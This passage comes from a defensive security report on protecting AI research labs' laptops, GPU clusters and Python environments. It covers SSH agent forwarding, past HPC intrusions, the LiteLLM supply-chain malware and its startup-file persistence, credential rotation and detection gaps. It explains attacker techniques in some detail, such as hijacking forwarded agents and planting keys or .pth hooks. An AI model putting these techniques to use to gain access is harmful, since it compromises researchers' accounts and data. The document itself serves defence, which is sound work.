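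As in the Cyberhaven case, a security key couldn't have helped, because the page was real. GitHub lets an organisation require an administrator's approval before an application can access its repositories, and Google and Microsoft offer similar controls. Somebody has to review these requests promptly, or researchers will look for ways around the rule. After an incident, the lab also has to revoke the application's access, since changing the password doesn't necessarily do so.

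Malware can copy a session cookie after someone logs in with a security key. At CircleCI, malware did this after a two-factor login. A lab therefore still needs device-bound cookies and extra checks before sensitive actions.

### Programs that can't touch a key

A job that starts on the cluster at night can't rely on someone to touch a security key, so it uses an API token or a key file. The researcher may have used her security key to create the token, but anyone who copies the token can use it without the device.

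Cloudflare's staff used security keys, but an attacker still breached the company in November 2023 using credentials that belonged to programs and so required no security-key check. Intruders had stolen Cloudflare credentials in an earlier breach of Okta. Cloudflare failed to replace one access token and three service-account credentials, out of thousands, because it mistakenly believed they were unused. The attacker used these to enter its internal wiki, bug database and source code system.

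The table suggests a safer arrangement for four common research tasks.

| Task | Usual credential | Safer arrangement | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queued job saves checkpoints | Permanent cloud key | Temporary credentials that can write to one folder | Overwrite checkpoints in that folder |
| A researcher logs in to a cloud tool on a server without a screen | Device code or pasted token | Device codes only for requests from the cluster; a token that expires within a day | Act as the researcher until it expires |
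| A scheduled evaluation downloads a private model | Hub token for the whole account | Read-only token for that model | Copy the model |
| A script copies files to the cluster every night | Ordinary SSH key | Separate SSH key limited to one command and one source address | Misuse that command from the same address |

These arrangements take time to set up, and a researcher testing an idea for one afternoon may not bother. A cluster team can make them more common by supplying job templates that already use temporary credentials.

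### SSH keys in hardware

OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, added support for FIDO security keys in *Release 8.2* (2020). An SSH key created with one of these devices consists of a file on the laptop and a secret that can't leave the device. At each login, the device combines the two to derive the private key that signs the server's challenge.

Logging in takes both the SSH key file and the hardware security key, as the cryptographer Valsorda notes. A poisoned package that copies only the file therefore gets nothing it can use elsewhere, and a thief who steals only the device can't log in either. OpenSSH can also store the file's contents on the device, which helps a researcher who moves between computers but makes a stolen device more useful to a thief. OpenSSH recommends setting a PIN before creating such a key.

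By default, the security key requires a touch for every signature, and the server rejects a signature made without one. Malware on a researcher's laptop can therefore request a signature but can't supply the touch. But most security keys have no screen to show which login she is approving, so malware could send its own request just when she expects to touch the key for a normal login. The touch also covers only the login, and the connection can then stay open all day.

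Touching a security key a few times a day is easy, but automated work can require far more touches. A script that copies checkpoints every 30 minutes would need 16 touches during an eight-hour night, and one that opens a separate connection to each of 64 machines would need 64 in a row.

OpenSSH lets users turn off the touch requirement with the "no-touch-required" option. The researcher has to set it when she creates the key, and the server has to accept it, which she can often arrange herself by adding the option to her authorized_keys file on the cluster. In current versions, administrators can override this and always require a touch, but her automated nightly copy would then fail, and she might go back to an ordinary key file.

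That would be worse than using a hardware key without the touch requirement, because an intruder still can't copy the key. But an overnight script needs the key plugged in all night, and during that time malware on the laptop can log in without limit.

A better arrangement is to keep the touch requirement for human logins and give the copying script its own restricted key. The cluster can also save checkpoints directly to cloud storage under its own identity, so the laptop doesn't have to connect at night. Short-lived SSH certificates are another option for automated logins.

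### What AI developers say they require

Large technology companies that develop AI have published the clearest statements about staff logins. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. In April 2025, Microsoft reported that 92% of its employees' productivity accounts used phishing-resistant login methods. Both figures are self-reported and cover people's accounts, so they don't count the API tokens and key files that the companies' researchers use.

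OpenAI and Anthropic have put more emphasis on what happens after login. In 2024, OpenAI described research infrastructure that monitors for unusual logins and grants sensitive access for a limited time. When Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, it highlighted control over which programs staff computers can run and a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights. The two-person rule would make one researcher's stolen session less useful, unless the intruder can also obtain the second person's approval. In LiteLLM's October attack, the intruder got past a two-person rule with tokens stolen from two engineers.

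## SSH keys and agent forwarding between laptops and GPU clusters

A researcher normally logs in to a GPU cluster with an SSH key, and often connects from there to a second cluster or a storage server. An intruder who controls one of these machines may be able to use her access to reach the others. Intruders moved between research computing centres in this way in the United States in 2004 and across Europe in 2020.

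### Public-key login and the SSH agent

A researcher creates a key pair on her laptop and adds the public key to authorized_keys in her home directory on the cluster. When she logs in, the server looks for the key there. Her SSH program signs a message containing her username and an identifier unique to the connection, and the server verifies the signature.

An SSH agent keeps a researcher's decrypted key in memory after she enters the passphrase once, so she does not have to retype it for every connection. The agent does not reveal the key, but anyone who can send it requests can log in as the key's owner. In *SSH agent restriction*, Miller (2022) calls the agent a frequently exploited target.

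Programs reach the agent through a socket, a special file that lets two programs communicate. OpenSSH 10.1 moved the socket out of the shared /tmp directory, so a program that can read /tmp and little else can no longer use the agent. A container that mounts the researcher's whole home directory can probably still reach the socket.

### How keys accumulate

SSH keys don't expire by themselves. A researcher who uses a separate key on each of three computers and has accounts on four clusters needs 12 authorized_keys entries. If she replaces one computer, she adds four more, and the four old ones keep working until somebody deletes them. An entry in a shared project account can keep working after she leaves her job, because the account stays open for her colleagues.

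A researcher may copy a private key to a login node to fetch data from another cluster, and create another key without a passphrase for a nightly script. Davenport (2026) writes in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that British researchers typically start on their university's cluster and work up to regional and national machines. Heavy users have accounts on as many of these machines as they can get.

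Cluster administrators can count the public keys on their system, but Davenport points out that they can't tell whether the matching private keys have passphrases or which machines hold them. TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions* requires a passphrase on every private key for its systems, but the university has to trust its users to comply.

Two other files help an intruder find out where a key works. SSH records every server the user has contacted in known_hosts, and its configuration file can list server names, usernames and the key for each. *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* cites logs from one break-in in which the attacker read known_hosts and immediately began connecting to the machines listed there. OpenSSH can hash the names in known_hosts, but the configuration file and the shell history may still contain them in plain text.

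### One entry on every node

On most clusters, all nodes share home directories stored on a file server, so one line in authorized_keys works on every node that lets the researcher log in. This is convenient for a job that runs on 64 nodes, but an intruder who adds a line from any node can also use it on all of them. Reinstalling that node doesn't remove the line, because it is stored on the file server. The tampered Claude Code extension added such a line.

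In 2004, an intruder at the San Diego Supercomputer Center added SSH keys to users' accounts without administrator rights. Singer explains in *tempting fate* that a file server accepted whatever user number a program claimed to have, so the intruder could write to any ordinary user's files. The intruder also copied Singer's inbox. The staff took weeks to find the cause, and before they could fix it, the intruder deleted a couple of home directories. The centre then disconnected itself from the internet until it had closed the hole.

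Cluster administrators can avoid this problem by keeping the lists of accepted keys outside the home directories, where only administrators can change them. Researchers then have to ask for a key to be added, or use a web form, each time they get a new laptop.

### Agent forwarding step by step

Agent forwarding lets a researcher log in from one remote machine to another without copying her private key to either:

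1. She turns on forwarding and connects from her laptop to the cluster's login node.
2. The SSH server on the login node creates a socket there that leads back to the agent on her laptop.
3. She starts a second SSH connection, from the login node to a storage server, which requires a signature from her private key.
4. The SSH program on the login node sends the signing request into the socket, and the request travels through the first connection to her laptop.
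5. The agent signs it and returns the signature, and the storage server lets her in.

File permissions keep other ordinary users away from the socket, but an administrator can bypass them. *The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding* (2019) quotes the warning about this in OpenSSH's manual. An intruder with administrator rights on the login node can open their own connection to the storage server and send the signing request through the researcher's socket. The agent signs it because a forwarded request normally looks the same as a local one.

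The intruder never sees the private key and loses access to the agent when the researcher disconnects. But a single login to the storage server may be enough to add a new key there, and that key keeps working after she disconnects.

In April 2019, an attacker used forwarded SSH agents to spread through the machines of Matrix.org, a server for an open messaging network. The attacker had entered through an outdated build-automation program in March and left malicious code on a build machine. On 4 April, a member of the operations team logged in to that machine with a forwarded agent, and the code used the agent to add the attacker's key to the administrator accounts of as many other machines as it could. The next day, the attacker reached two more machines through another developer's agent. When the operators investigated on 10 April, they found the same unknown key on 19 machines.

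Several people on the team had their laptops forward the agent to every Matrix.org server because they trusted those servers. Users are usually advised to forward only to machines they trust, but they can't easily tell when one is no longer trustworthy. The servers also allowed administrators to log in directly over SSH, and each person's key gave access to many machines. The attacker put a new key in authorized_keys2, an older file name that the servers still accepted, so anyone checking only authorized_keys would have missed it.

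The attacker later wrote on GitHub that banning agent forwarding could have prevented the "complete compromise". The operators largely agreed and disabled forwarding on all their servers. A ban wouldn't have kept the attacker off the first build machine, though.

### Jump-host connections

A jump-host connection, which OpenSSH calls ProxyJump, reaches the same storage server without exposing the agent. The laptop connects to the login node, then sets up a second encrypted SSH connection to the storage server inside the first, so the login node relays data it can't read. The program that needs the agent's signature runs on the laptop, so the agent doesn't have to be forwarded. An intruder on the login node could impersonate the storage server, but if the researcher had connected to that server before, the laptop would normally warn that the server's key had changed.

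Suppose that 60 researchers connect through a compromised login node in one day, and that each researcher's keys work on five other hosts. If all of them forward their agents, the intruder could use those agents to log in to up to 60 × 5 = 300 accounts on other hosts.

| How the researchers reach the other hosts | What the intruder can use | Logins within reach | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys without passphrases, kept on the login node | Copies of the keys | Up to 300 | Until somebody removes the matching entries |
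| Forwarded agents | Signatures | Up to 300 | While each researcher is connected |
| Jump-host connections | Nothing from the agents | None | Not applicable |

The estimate is the number of accounts, not machines. If every researcher uses the same five hosts, the intruder gets 60 accounts on each, or 300 in total. The real number would be lower if some hosts also required a one-time code, or if some researchers disconnected before the intruder noticed them.

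Jump-host connections don't protect the compromised cluster, where an intruder with administrator access can act as any user and add keys to the shared home directories. Jump-host connections also don't suit a job that must fetch data after the researcher closes her laptop.

In May 2020, a year after the Matrix.org breach, the Swedish centre NSC told its users to keep no private keys on clusters, even passphrase-protected ones, and to use agent forwarding when copying files between clusters (Engström 2020, *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad*). The advice is defensible, because a thief can use a copied key for much longer than a forwarded agent. For regular copying, however, a restricted key is safer than either an ordinary key or agent forwarding.

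### The American intrusions of 2004

The intruder at San Diego was part of a larger campaign that relied mainly on stolen passwords and keys rather than forwarded agents. Stanford ITSS's *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* (2004) warned that somebody was deliberately targeting academic and high-performance computing. An attacker with administrator rights on a machine could replace its SSH program with one that recorded passwords, private keys and passphrases, so a passphrase did not protect a researcher who typed it there.

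Singer's account shows how this spread from one institution to the next. In late March, the San Diego logs recorded a user logging in from a partner site, where the attacker had stolen the user's password. Within a minute, the same user logged in from a home internet connection in the Pacific Northwest. Logins followed immediately on every other system where the user had an account.

The intruder gained administrator rights on eight of the centre's several hundred machines. Staff had installed the relevant updates on some of them but hadn't restarted them, so the old software was still running. Singer argues that a firewall wouldn't have helped, because the intruder came in over SSH as legitimate users did, often from the same outside institutions. After the centre changed several thousand users' passwords, Singer still saw the intruder logging in to compromised accounts.

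### The European intrusions of 2020

In May 2020, several European supercomputing centres found a backdoor that gave ordinary users administrator rights. Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology describe the attack in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*. In every case, the attackers had logged in over SSH with credentials stolen from legitimate users. They then collected private keys, shell histories, password files and password manager databases.

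The attackers immediately used private keys without passphrases to reach further systems, and there were hints that they also tried to crack the passphrases on other keys. Some users' workstations and laptops were also compromised, as were servers that submitted jobs automatically. Buchmüller and colleagues don't say which machine was compromised first, so the case shows that one campaign can compromise both laptops and clusters, but not that this one began on a laptop.

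Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, which took its cluster offline on 13 May. He believed the intruders had come from other centres where Bath's users also had accounts. That evening, the operators of a regional machine suggested disabling all SSH keys, and he noted that this would cause users a lot of friction. The cluster reopened on 22 May, although his team didn't know how the attackers had gained administrator rights. He said in 2026 that there was still no public explanation.

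The intruders could identify the next centre to attack from a user's files, but warnings reached other centres less directly. Staff at ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, heard about the attack from the German centre at Jülich through the German and British offices of the manufacturer, Cray. At Bath, the mail system marked emails about the incident as spam.

Nobody has established the attackers' motive. A European security team quoted by Infosecurity Magazine said the attackers wanted computing time, presumably for mining cryptocurrency. But the University of Edinburgh, which ran ARCHER, called reports of mining there incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Edinburgh also found no evidence that the incident had affected research data. Buchmüller and colleagues report that most affected systems contained no mining software,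 and Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage.

Researchers lost weeks of work during the clean-up. The German research centre HZDR deleted every SSH key in its central systems, including those for its code host, according to its notice to users, *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys*. LRZ (2020), in Munich, planned at first to let users retrieve their results only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. KIT reopened its two machines in mid-June without SSH keys, which stopped the automated workflows that depended on them.

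### Certificates that expire within a day

An SSH certificate is a public key that a central authority has signed, together with the owner's identity and an expiry time. According to GÉANT, a login node checks the signature and expiry time, then matches the identity to a local account. The node doesn't need an entry for each key, so administrators have no entries to remove when a researcher leaves a project.

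Finland's national centre, CSC, requires certificates on its Roihu supercomputer, and they are valid for 24 hours. The Swiss centre CSCS accepts only keys it has signed and no longer allows password logins over SSH, according to CSCS's *Using SSH*.

A 24-hour limit on SSH certificates would stop someone who buys a stolen key a week later, but probably not attackers like those of 2020, who used unprotected keys at once. An intruder can also misuse a forwarded agent that holds a valid certificate. If the cluster still reads authorized_keys, a key planted there works no matter how soon certificates expire.

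Daily renewal can also break automated work. AiiDA (2025), which makes software for running scientific workflows, describes a user who renewed his key for CSCS's Alps system as usual. His next connection failed with an error that the key "cannot be used for signing". CSC tells users who can't log in to check, among other things, that they have signed the right key, that the certificate is still valid and that SSH is using the matching private key. A week-long workflow needs about seven renewals, so a centre that requires daily certificates has to offer a separate arrangement for unattended jobs.

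According to Debian's notes on the update, OpenSSH 10.1 now removes a certificate from the agent five minutes after it expires. This makes confusion over expired certificates less likely.

### Limits on forwarded agents

Users don't need agent forwarding if a jump-host connection is enough, and OpenSSH's client leaves forwarding off by default. Administrators can also refuse it on the server, but OpenSSH's DisableForwarding setting failed to block agent forwarding until version 10.0 fixed it. An intruder with administrator rights could change the server's settings, so the setting on the laptop matters more.

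Researchers who need forwarding can limit where a key works. Since version 8.9, OpenSSH's agent can accept a list of permitted destinations and routes for each key. A researcher might allow her key to log in to the cluster, and from there only to one storage server. The signing request includes the destination server's public key, so an intruder can't pass off one destination as another. In the example of 60 researchers, a limit of one onward host each would reduce the logins an intruder could reach from 300 to 60.

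The intruder can still reach the destinations on the list, so Miller advises treating each permission as lending the intermediate machine the key.

These limits take some upkeep. The researcher's laptop and any server she reaches through a forwarded agent need a current version of OpenSSH, and known_hosts must contain the right server keys when she sets the limits. The agent doesn't normally give a reason when it refuses a request. In the OpenSSH mailing list thread *Please help test recent changes*, one administrator dreaded having to search every list of limits whenever a jump host's address changed.

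The feature has also had a security flaw. OpenSSH (2026) reported in August that a forwarded connection could bypass the feature's limits if somebody had locked the agent, and fixed the flaw in version 10.5.

The agent can instead ask for confirmation before each signature. Miller says that few people use this option, and that an attacker can time a request for when the researcher expects one, because the prompt doesn't name the destination. Hardware-backed keys that require a touch have the same weakness.

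### Central key registries and access brokers

After the 2020 attack, KIT stopped reading authorized_keys files in home directories. Users now register their keys on a website, and the cluster fetches the valid keys from this registry at every login. KIT (2020) combined the registry with one-time codes. In 2005, Singer thought it was too expensive to give every user a token for such codes, but many of KIT's users could install an app on their phones instead.

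KIT has separate rules for people and for automated jobs:

| | Interactive keys | Command keys for automation |
|---|---|---|
| What they can run | Any command | One command |
| Where they work from | No fixed address | One address or a small group of addresses |
| Second factor | A code at most once an hour | None |
| Approval | None | An administrator checks each key |
| Lifetime | Six months | One month |

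After an incident, administrators can revoke a user's keys in one place instead of searching every home directory. They can also check an unfamiliar key against a list. Such a list helped Matrix.org's operators recognise that the attacker's key didn't belong, but only after they had started looking.

When a user enters the hourly code, the registry unlocks all of her interactive keys for an hour, so a thief who has copied one could presumably use it during that hour too. If each command key needs replacing every month, a centre with 50 automated workflows would have to handle 600 registrations a year. A researcher whose command key lapses on a Saturday may lose a weekend of results.

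An access broker can replace the long-lived key on the laptop. The researcher logs in to the broker through the organisation's single sign-on page, and the broker opens the connection to the cluster or issues a credential for that session. It can also record who connected to which machine, and administrators can revoke a departing employee's access in one step.

However, a broker that can reach every cluster is a valuable target. In one attack on Sysdig's marimo decoys, a stolen SSH key was enough to log in to the gateway of an internal network, so a broker should require more than a key. File-copying tools and code editors have to work through the broker, or researchers will ask for exceptions. A broker outage can lock everyone out, so the centre needs an emergency login that doesn't depend on the broker, with an alert each time somebody uses it.

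## Persistence in Python and notebook environments

Python and Jupyter automatically run certain files before the researcher's own code. Malware in one of these files runs again whenever Python or Jupyter starts, even after the researcher replaces a stolen SSH key. It usually doesn't need administrator rights, because most of the files belong to the researcher's account.

### What Python runs before the researcher's program

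When Python starts, a standard module called site finds the folders that hold installed packages. The main one is site-packages, and every virtual environment (a separate set of packages for one project) has its own. The module reads every .pth file in site-packages. Warsaw (2026) explains in *PEP 829*, a proposal to change how Python starts, that a line in such a file normally names another folder to search for packages. But if the line begins with "import", Python executes it as code. Python then imports two optional modules, sitecustomize and usercustomize, before running the researcher's program.

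Legitimate tools depend on these files. If a researcher installs her own library in editable mode, so that her changes take effect without reinstalling, Python can find the source folder through a .pth file. The packaging tool setuptools also uses one to keep old installation scripts working, according to *Idea*, a thread on Python's developer forum. *PEP 648*, a Python Enhancement Proposal, describes sitecustomize as the usual way for system administrators to adjust Python for a whole machine.

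Python has an option to skip the site module, but few researchers could use it because Python then can't find the packages in site-packages.

### Startup files in notebooks, shells and services

Jupyter has startup files of its own, and so do the shell and the operating system.

| Place | When it runs | Honest use | What a defender should inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| .pth file in site-packages | Every Python start in that environment | Editable installs, test tools | Lines that begin with "import"; files that no installed package lists |
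| sitecustomize module | Every Python start that can find it | An administrator's settings | Any copy the administrator didn't write |
| usercustomize module | Every Python start that reads the user's own package folder | Personal settings | Any copy at all, since few people have one |
| IPython startup folder | Every start of a standard Python notebook kernel | Loading favourite libraries | Every script in the folder |
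| Jupyter server configuration | Every server start | Port, password and folder settings | Code that does more than set options, in the home directory and the environment |
| Jupyter server extension | Every server start, if enabled | Git panels, GPU monitors | Enabled extensions that aren't on an approved list |
| Kernel definition | When the researcher opens a notebook with that kernel | Choosing between environments or languages | The launch command and the environment variables it sets |
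| Activation script | When she activates the environment in a shell | Setting library paths | Scripts that differ from those in a fresh environment |
| User-level service | At login, on a timer, or at boot if the system allows it | File synchronisation, background tools | Which program each service starts, and who installed it |

Some packages add themselves to these places during installation. For example, a Python package can include a settings file that enables its Jupyter extension without the researcher running another command. Restarting the kernel doesn't stop a startup hook, because the new Python process runs the same files.

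*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends looking for .pth files that contain more than a folder name. This will also turn up files from setuptools and other harmless tools, so it helps to compare the results with a fresh environment with the same packages. The article's search command starts Python to locate the folder, which would run the malware on an infected machine. Running "pip show litellm", the check that LiteLLM gave its users in March, would do the same. Listing the folder's contents from the shell avoids starting Python.

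MITRE considers startup hooks hard to prevent because they misuse a normal feature of Python. A lab can still give a separate account ownership of its shared environments, so that notebooks and jobs can read them but not add files. This doesn't help if someone uses that account to install a poisoned package. It also means that researchers who need another library mid-experiment have to ask for it.

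### The October and March versions of LiteLLM

The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, version 1.107.0, used two of Python's startup mechanisms. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, that starting Python in an affected environment could be enough to trigger credential theft. Singh describes three added files. A 12-byte .pth file loaded a credential stealer, and a sitecustomize module started a background program.

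Every hour, the background program read a server address from a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, then downloaded and ran code from that server. The attacker could switch servers by editing the file. If a researcher replaced her keys while the program was still running, it could have stolen the new ones within an hour.

Of the two March versions, only 1.82.8 had a startup hook, a .pth file. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that the March malware's last step was to install a service that kept running and checked for further programs to download. ITPro lists the service's script in a hidden settings folder in the user's home directory, which suggests a user-level service.

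The October attacker also seems to have avoided the endless Python launches that exposed version 1.82.8. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that the October malware set an environment variable to prevent a second copy from running.

### What an uninstall leaves behind

Each Python package comes with a list of its files, called RECORD, and pip deletes the listed files when it uninstalls the package. The March .pth file and the three October files were on their packages' lists, so pip should have removed them. Snyk points out that being listed also let the March file pass pip's integrity check. The check compares each file with the publisher's list, which the attacker had written.

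But pip runs in Python, so the hook runs before pip deletes it. Uninstalling also doesn't stop a program that is already running, and pip has no record of files that the malware created later. The March service's script, for example, would have stayed in the home directory. Comet, which makes an experiment tracker, recommended in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* that users delete the whole virtual environment and create a new one. That removes more than uninstalling does, but it would still have left the service, which was outside the environment.

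For the October version, LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files from the shell, stop the background program and preferably rebuild the environment, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. LiteLLM also warned that a machine without these files isn't necessarily clean. The warning is justified because the background program could run any code the attacker supplied, including code that hid elsewhere. Trend Micro adds that teams should clear their package caches, which may still hold a copy of the bad version.

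### From the laptop to the cluster

A Python hook stays with its environment, which several machines may share. Suppose a researcher's Linux laptop mounts her project's shared disk, and she installs a poisoned package in an environment there to test her code. The cluster uses the same environment, so the hook runs on every node where her job starts Python. A job on 64 nodes with eight GPUs each typically starts one Python process per GPU, so the hook runs in 512 processes, on machines that may hold storage keys her laptop never had.

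Reinstalling the laptop doesn't remove an infected environment from the shared disk. A job that has been queued for two days can still start in that environment after everyone thinks the incident is over.

Environments built on a Mac don't normally run on a Linux cluster, but the researcher may build a Linux container image with the same package versions and send that. A hook can also be in the user's package folder, which is in her home directory and which pip uses for some installations. Ordinary virtual environments ignore this folder, but environments made with conda, a package manager popular in research, read it by default. On a cluster with shared home directories, one hook there can run on every node, in all her conda environments that use the same version of Python. Administrators can switch the folder off with an environment variable, but programs that need packages installed there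 will stop working.

### Proposals to restrict startup hooks

Python's developers accepted Warsaw's proposal on 24 April 2026 for version 3.15, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*. The proposal replaces the startup code in .pth files with separate .start files, which contain no code, only the name of a function in an installed package. One contributor to the proposal's forum thread, *PEP 829*, argued that this makes scanning easier because a scanner can look for a file type instead of recognising every way of writing an import line.

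The change would have done little against LiteLLM's attackers. Under the mid-April draft, import lines keep working for three years, and Python warns about them only if the user asks for detailed output. The .pth files from March and October would still have run. After the three years, an attacker can use a .start file, as Warsaw acknowledges, and the proposal doesn't restrict sitecustomize. A rule that let a lab choose which packages may run code at startup would be more useful. The new design allows for such a rule, but Warsaw leaves the details to a future proposal.

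Compatibility concerns have delayed stronger measures for years. Coverage tools, which record which lines of a program its tests run, can use a .pth file to begin recording as soon as Python starts. Contributors to *PEP 829* discussed having such tools launch the program themselves, but one doubted that the .pth format could change without breaking existing code. In an earlier discussion, *Deprecate and remove pth files*, a Python developer opposed removing startup code until a comparable replacement existed.

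Speed was another objection. Warsaw's first version used TOML, a structured format for settings. One participant found that Python took about 38 milliseconds to start normally and 141 when it also read one TOML file. Warsaw thought the extra time negligible but dropped TOML anyway.

*Idea* proposes that users approve each package that wants to install a startup file. This would probably have stopped the hooks in versions 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, since a researcher has no reason to expect one from LiteLLM. It wouldn't have affected the code that ran on import. *Prevent open(2)ing of `.pth` files during startup* would have Python stop reading .pth files altogether. Editable installs would then have to rely on activation scripts, which attackers can also modify.

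### Aqua's incomplete rotation

An intruder with a working token can keep access without a hook on the researcher's machine. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from the build automation of Trivy, the scanner that apparently led them to LiteLLM. Aqua Security replaced credentials after disclosing the theft, but later found that some of the old ones still worked. According to Trivy's advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, Aqua hadn't revoked all the old credentials at the same time, so the attacker could have used a valid token to copy the new secrets.

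Suppose a thief has a lab's code-host token, which can read the lab's secret store. On Monday, the lab replaces its cloud key and puts the new one in the store, and the thief copies it that evening. When the lab revokes the token on Wednesday, the thief still has a working cloud key that the lab believes is safe.

BoostSecurity Labs favours a simpler explanation, which Stephane Robert's blog summarises. At least 33 of Aqua's automated workflows used the stolen token, and BoostSecurity thinks Aqua very likely didn't replace it right away. The attacker might then have kept using it without needing any new secrets. Aqua said only that the attacker "could have" copied the new secrets, which leaves this explanation open. A lab should guard against both failures by keeping a complete list of its credentials and revoking them all at once.

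### The order of recovery

Recovery after a compromise should follow this order:

1. Isolate the workstation and stop every running or queued job that uses the same environment. Save the logs of the code host and cloud services, because the attacker may delete them. In October, the attacker used one stolen account to delete LiteLLM's build records, as Help Net Security reports.
2. Rebuild the workstation from a known image, and rebuild its Python environments from package versions that predate the attack.
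3. From a clean machine, revoke every credential that the infected machines could read, all together. Only then create new ones.
4. Check each account for SSH keys, tokens, applications and users that nobody in the lab added.

If the lab creates new credentials before isolating the infected machines, the malware can steal them too. Checking the accounts before revoking the old credentials is also unreliable, because the attacker can add another key after the check. If a check after revocation finds a key that the attacker added, the lab should revoke everything again, since the attacker may have used that key to copy the new secrets. Keys and accounts added by an attacker are easy to miss. LiteLLM's early investigation found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name on an internal system, although Jensen and Wang (2026) later said in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*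 that parts of the early findings were wrong.

Rebuilding a laptop may take an afternoon, and thieves may use stolen cloud keys before it is finished. A lab with a spare clean laptop can therefore use it to revoke the old credentials at once, and wait to issue new ones until the rebuild is done.

Revoking everything at once also interrupts other people's work. A training run can't save its results without its storage key, but if it saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, stopping it loses at most half an hour of computation, though the run must then wait for another place in the queue.

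The rebuilt machine can become infected again if the researcher restores her whole home directory from a backup, since many of the files in the table above are there. She should restore only her data and reviewed code, and recreate her settings from scratch. Administrators can't simply wipe a shared home directory on the cluster, so they have to inspect those files one by one, preferably from a machine that doesn't run the user's startup files.

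## Detection gaps on Linux workstations and notebook hubs

The first warning of an intrusion often comes from something other than security software. A crashing computer exposed LiteLLM's March malware, and CircleCI started investigating after a customer reported suspicious activity. Detection is harder on Linux research machines because they often have less monitoring and much of what a thief does looks like ordinary research.

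### What endpoint detection software records

Endpoint detection software runs a background program, called a sensor, on each machine. The sensor records each new process with its command line, its user account and the program that started it. It also records network connections, logins and some file activity. A central server checks these events against detection rules.

If a researcher imports a poisoned package that reads her SSH key, an endpoint sensor might record that a Python process opened the key file and connected to an unfamiliar address two seconds later. Either event alone is common, but a rule can raise an alert when they occur together. Many sensors skip most file reads because of the volume, so a lab should check that its product records reads of credential files.

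Every Linux program opens files and network connections through the kernel, so a sensor that collects events there can cover all programs. Linux's audit system, the older method, logs each event that matches a rule. A newer method, eBPF, lets administrators load small programs into the kernel that can discard uninteresting events early. In slides for a workshop at the SC25 supercomputing conference, the company ShorePoint named two eBPF tools, Lintap and Panhandle, for detailed event records. It also warned that the audit system's performance depends on the workload and that the order of its rules matters. A lab should therefore test a sensor on its own training jobs.

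### Why research machines report less

Security vendors test their sensors on particular kernel versions. GPU drivers also have to match the kernel, so a researcher may keep an old kernel that works with her driver or install a very new one for a new GPU. On an unsupported kernel, the sensor may record less or fail to start. A lab can choose a sensor that adapts to different kernels, test it with each driver release, and raise an alert when a machine stops reporting.

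Researchers also worry that a sensor will slow down training. A slowdown of 2% adds more than 14 hours to a 30-day run. The slowdown is likely to be greatest if the sensor records every file access, because a training job may open millions of small image files. A sensor that records only new processes, network connections and reads of credential files skips most of those events.

Containers make the records harder to interpret. A sensor on the host can observe processes in every container, but it may record only that "root" started Python in a container with a random identifier. If the cluster deletes the container after the job, investigators can't examine its contents. The scheduler should record each container's image, job and user.

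Many researchers have administrator rights on their workstations because they install drivers themselves, so they can remove a sensor that gets in the way or never install one. A lab can find machines without a sensor by comparing the computers that log in to its services with those that send sensor events.

### NIST's guidance for research clusters

The American standards agency NIST has adapted its general security rules to supercomputers. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), adds guidance or comments to 60 security measures. The final version, which NIST released in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), lists training AI models among the uses of these systems.

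The draft gives logging the highest priority on the machines that administrators use to manage the cluster, followed by login nodes. Storage and compute nodes come last because a parallel job can make many nodes log the same event, and heavy logging can slow the system. But an intruder with a researcher's SSH key can do a lot of damage on login and compute nodes alone. Logging each job's owner, script and container image at the scheduler can cover part of this gap with one record per job, however many nodes the job uses.

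Guo and colleagues consider real-time scanning of processes the most effective protection against malware on a cluster. Regular scans of large file systems are often infeasible and slow down storage. Allow lists of programs may also be impractical where researchers compile their own software, because somebody would have to update the lists continuously. The draft instead recommends isolating users from each other and from the management machines. Large data transfers can overwhelm network monitoring, so the draft suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic to avoid slowing the original.

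The draft also assumes that researchers log in from computers with malware protection that scans data before it reaches the cluster. This assumption is weak for Linux workstations that researchers administer themselves. The cluster may run only light checks because the workstation is expected to have scanned the data, even though the workstation has no sensor.

### Code inside a notebook

When a researcher opens a notebook, the sensor records the start of one Python process, the notebook kernel. Her code then runs inside that process. If a cell reads a key file, the sensor may record the read, but not which cell caused it. Shell commands run from a cell are easier to see because each one starts a new process.

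The notebook server can fill in some of the missing detail by logging each cell's code, the user's name and the time before it passes the code to the notebook kernel. It should send each entry to another machine immediately, because the server and the notebook kernel often run under the same account, so malware in a notebook could alter a local log.

A notebook's execution log contains the code in each cell, but not the code that the cell imports. If a researcher runs "import litellm", the log shows only that line, though the library may run thousands. Malware in a Python startup file can run before the first cell. Python's audit hooks report imports, file access and connections from inside the process, but malicious code in the same process can interfere with them. Linux kernel events are harder to interfere with. An investigator who matches their timestamps to the execution log may find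 that Python opened the SSH key one second after a particular cell began.

Execution logs can also be worth stealing, because they can contain unpublished methods and any tokens that researchers paste into cells. A lab that collects these logs should restrict who can read them and delete them after a set time.

### Several users behind one account

Some notebook hubs run everyone's notebooks under one service account, or give every container the same cloud identity. Suppose 40 researchers use such a hub, and the storage log shows that "notebook-service" downloaded a model checkpoint at 2:14 a.m. The log doesn't identify whose notebook made the request, so the lab may have to examine all 40 notebooks and revoke everyone's tokens.

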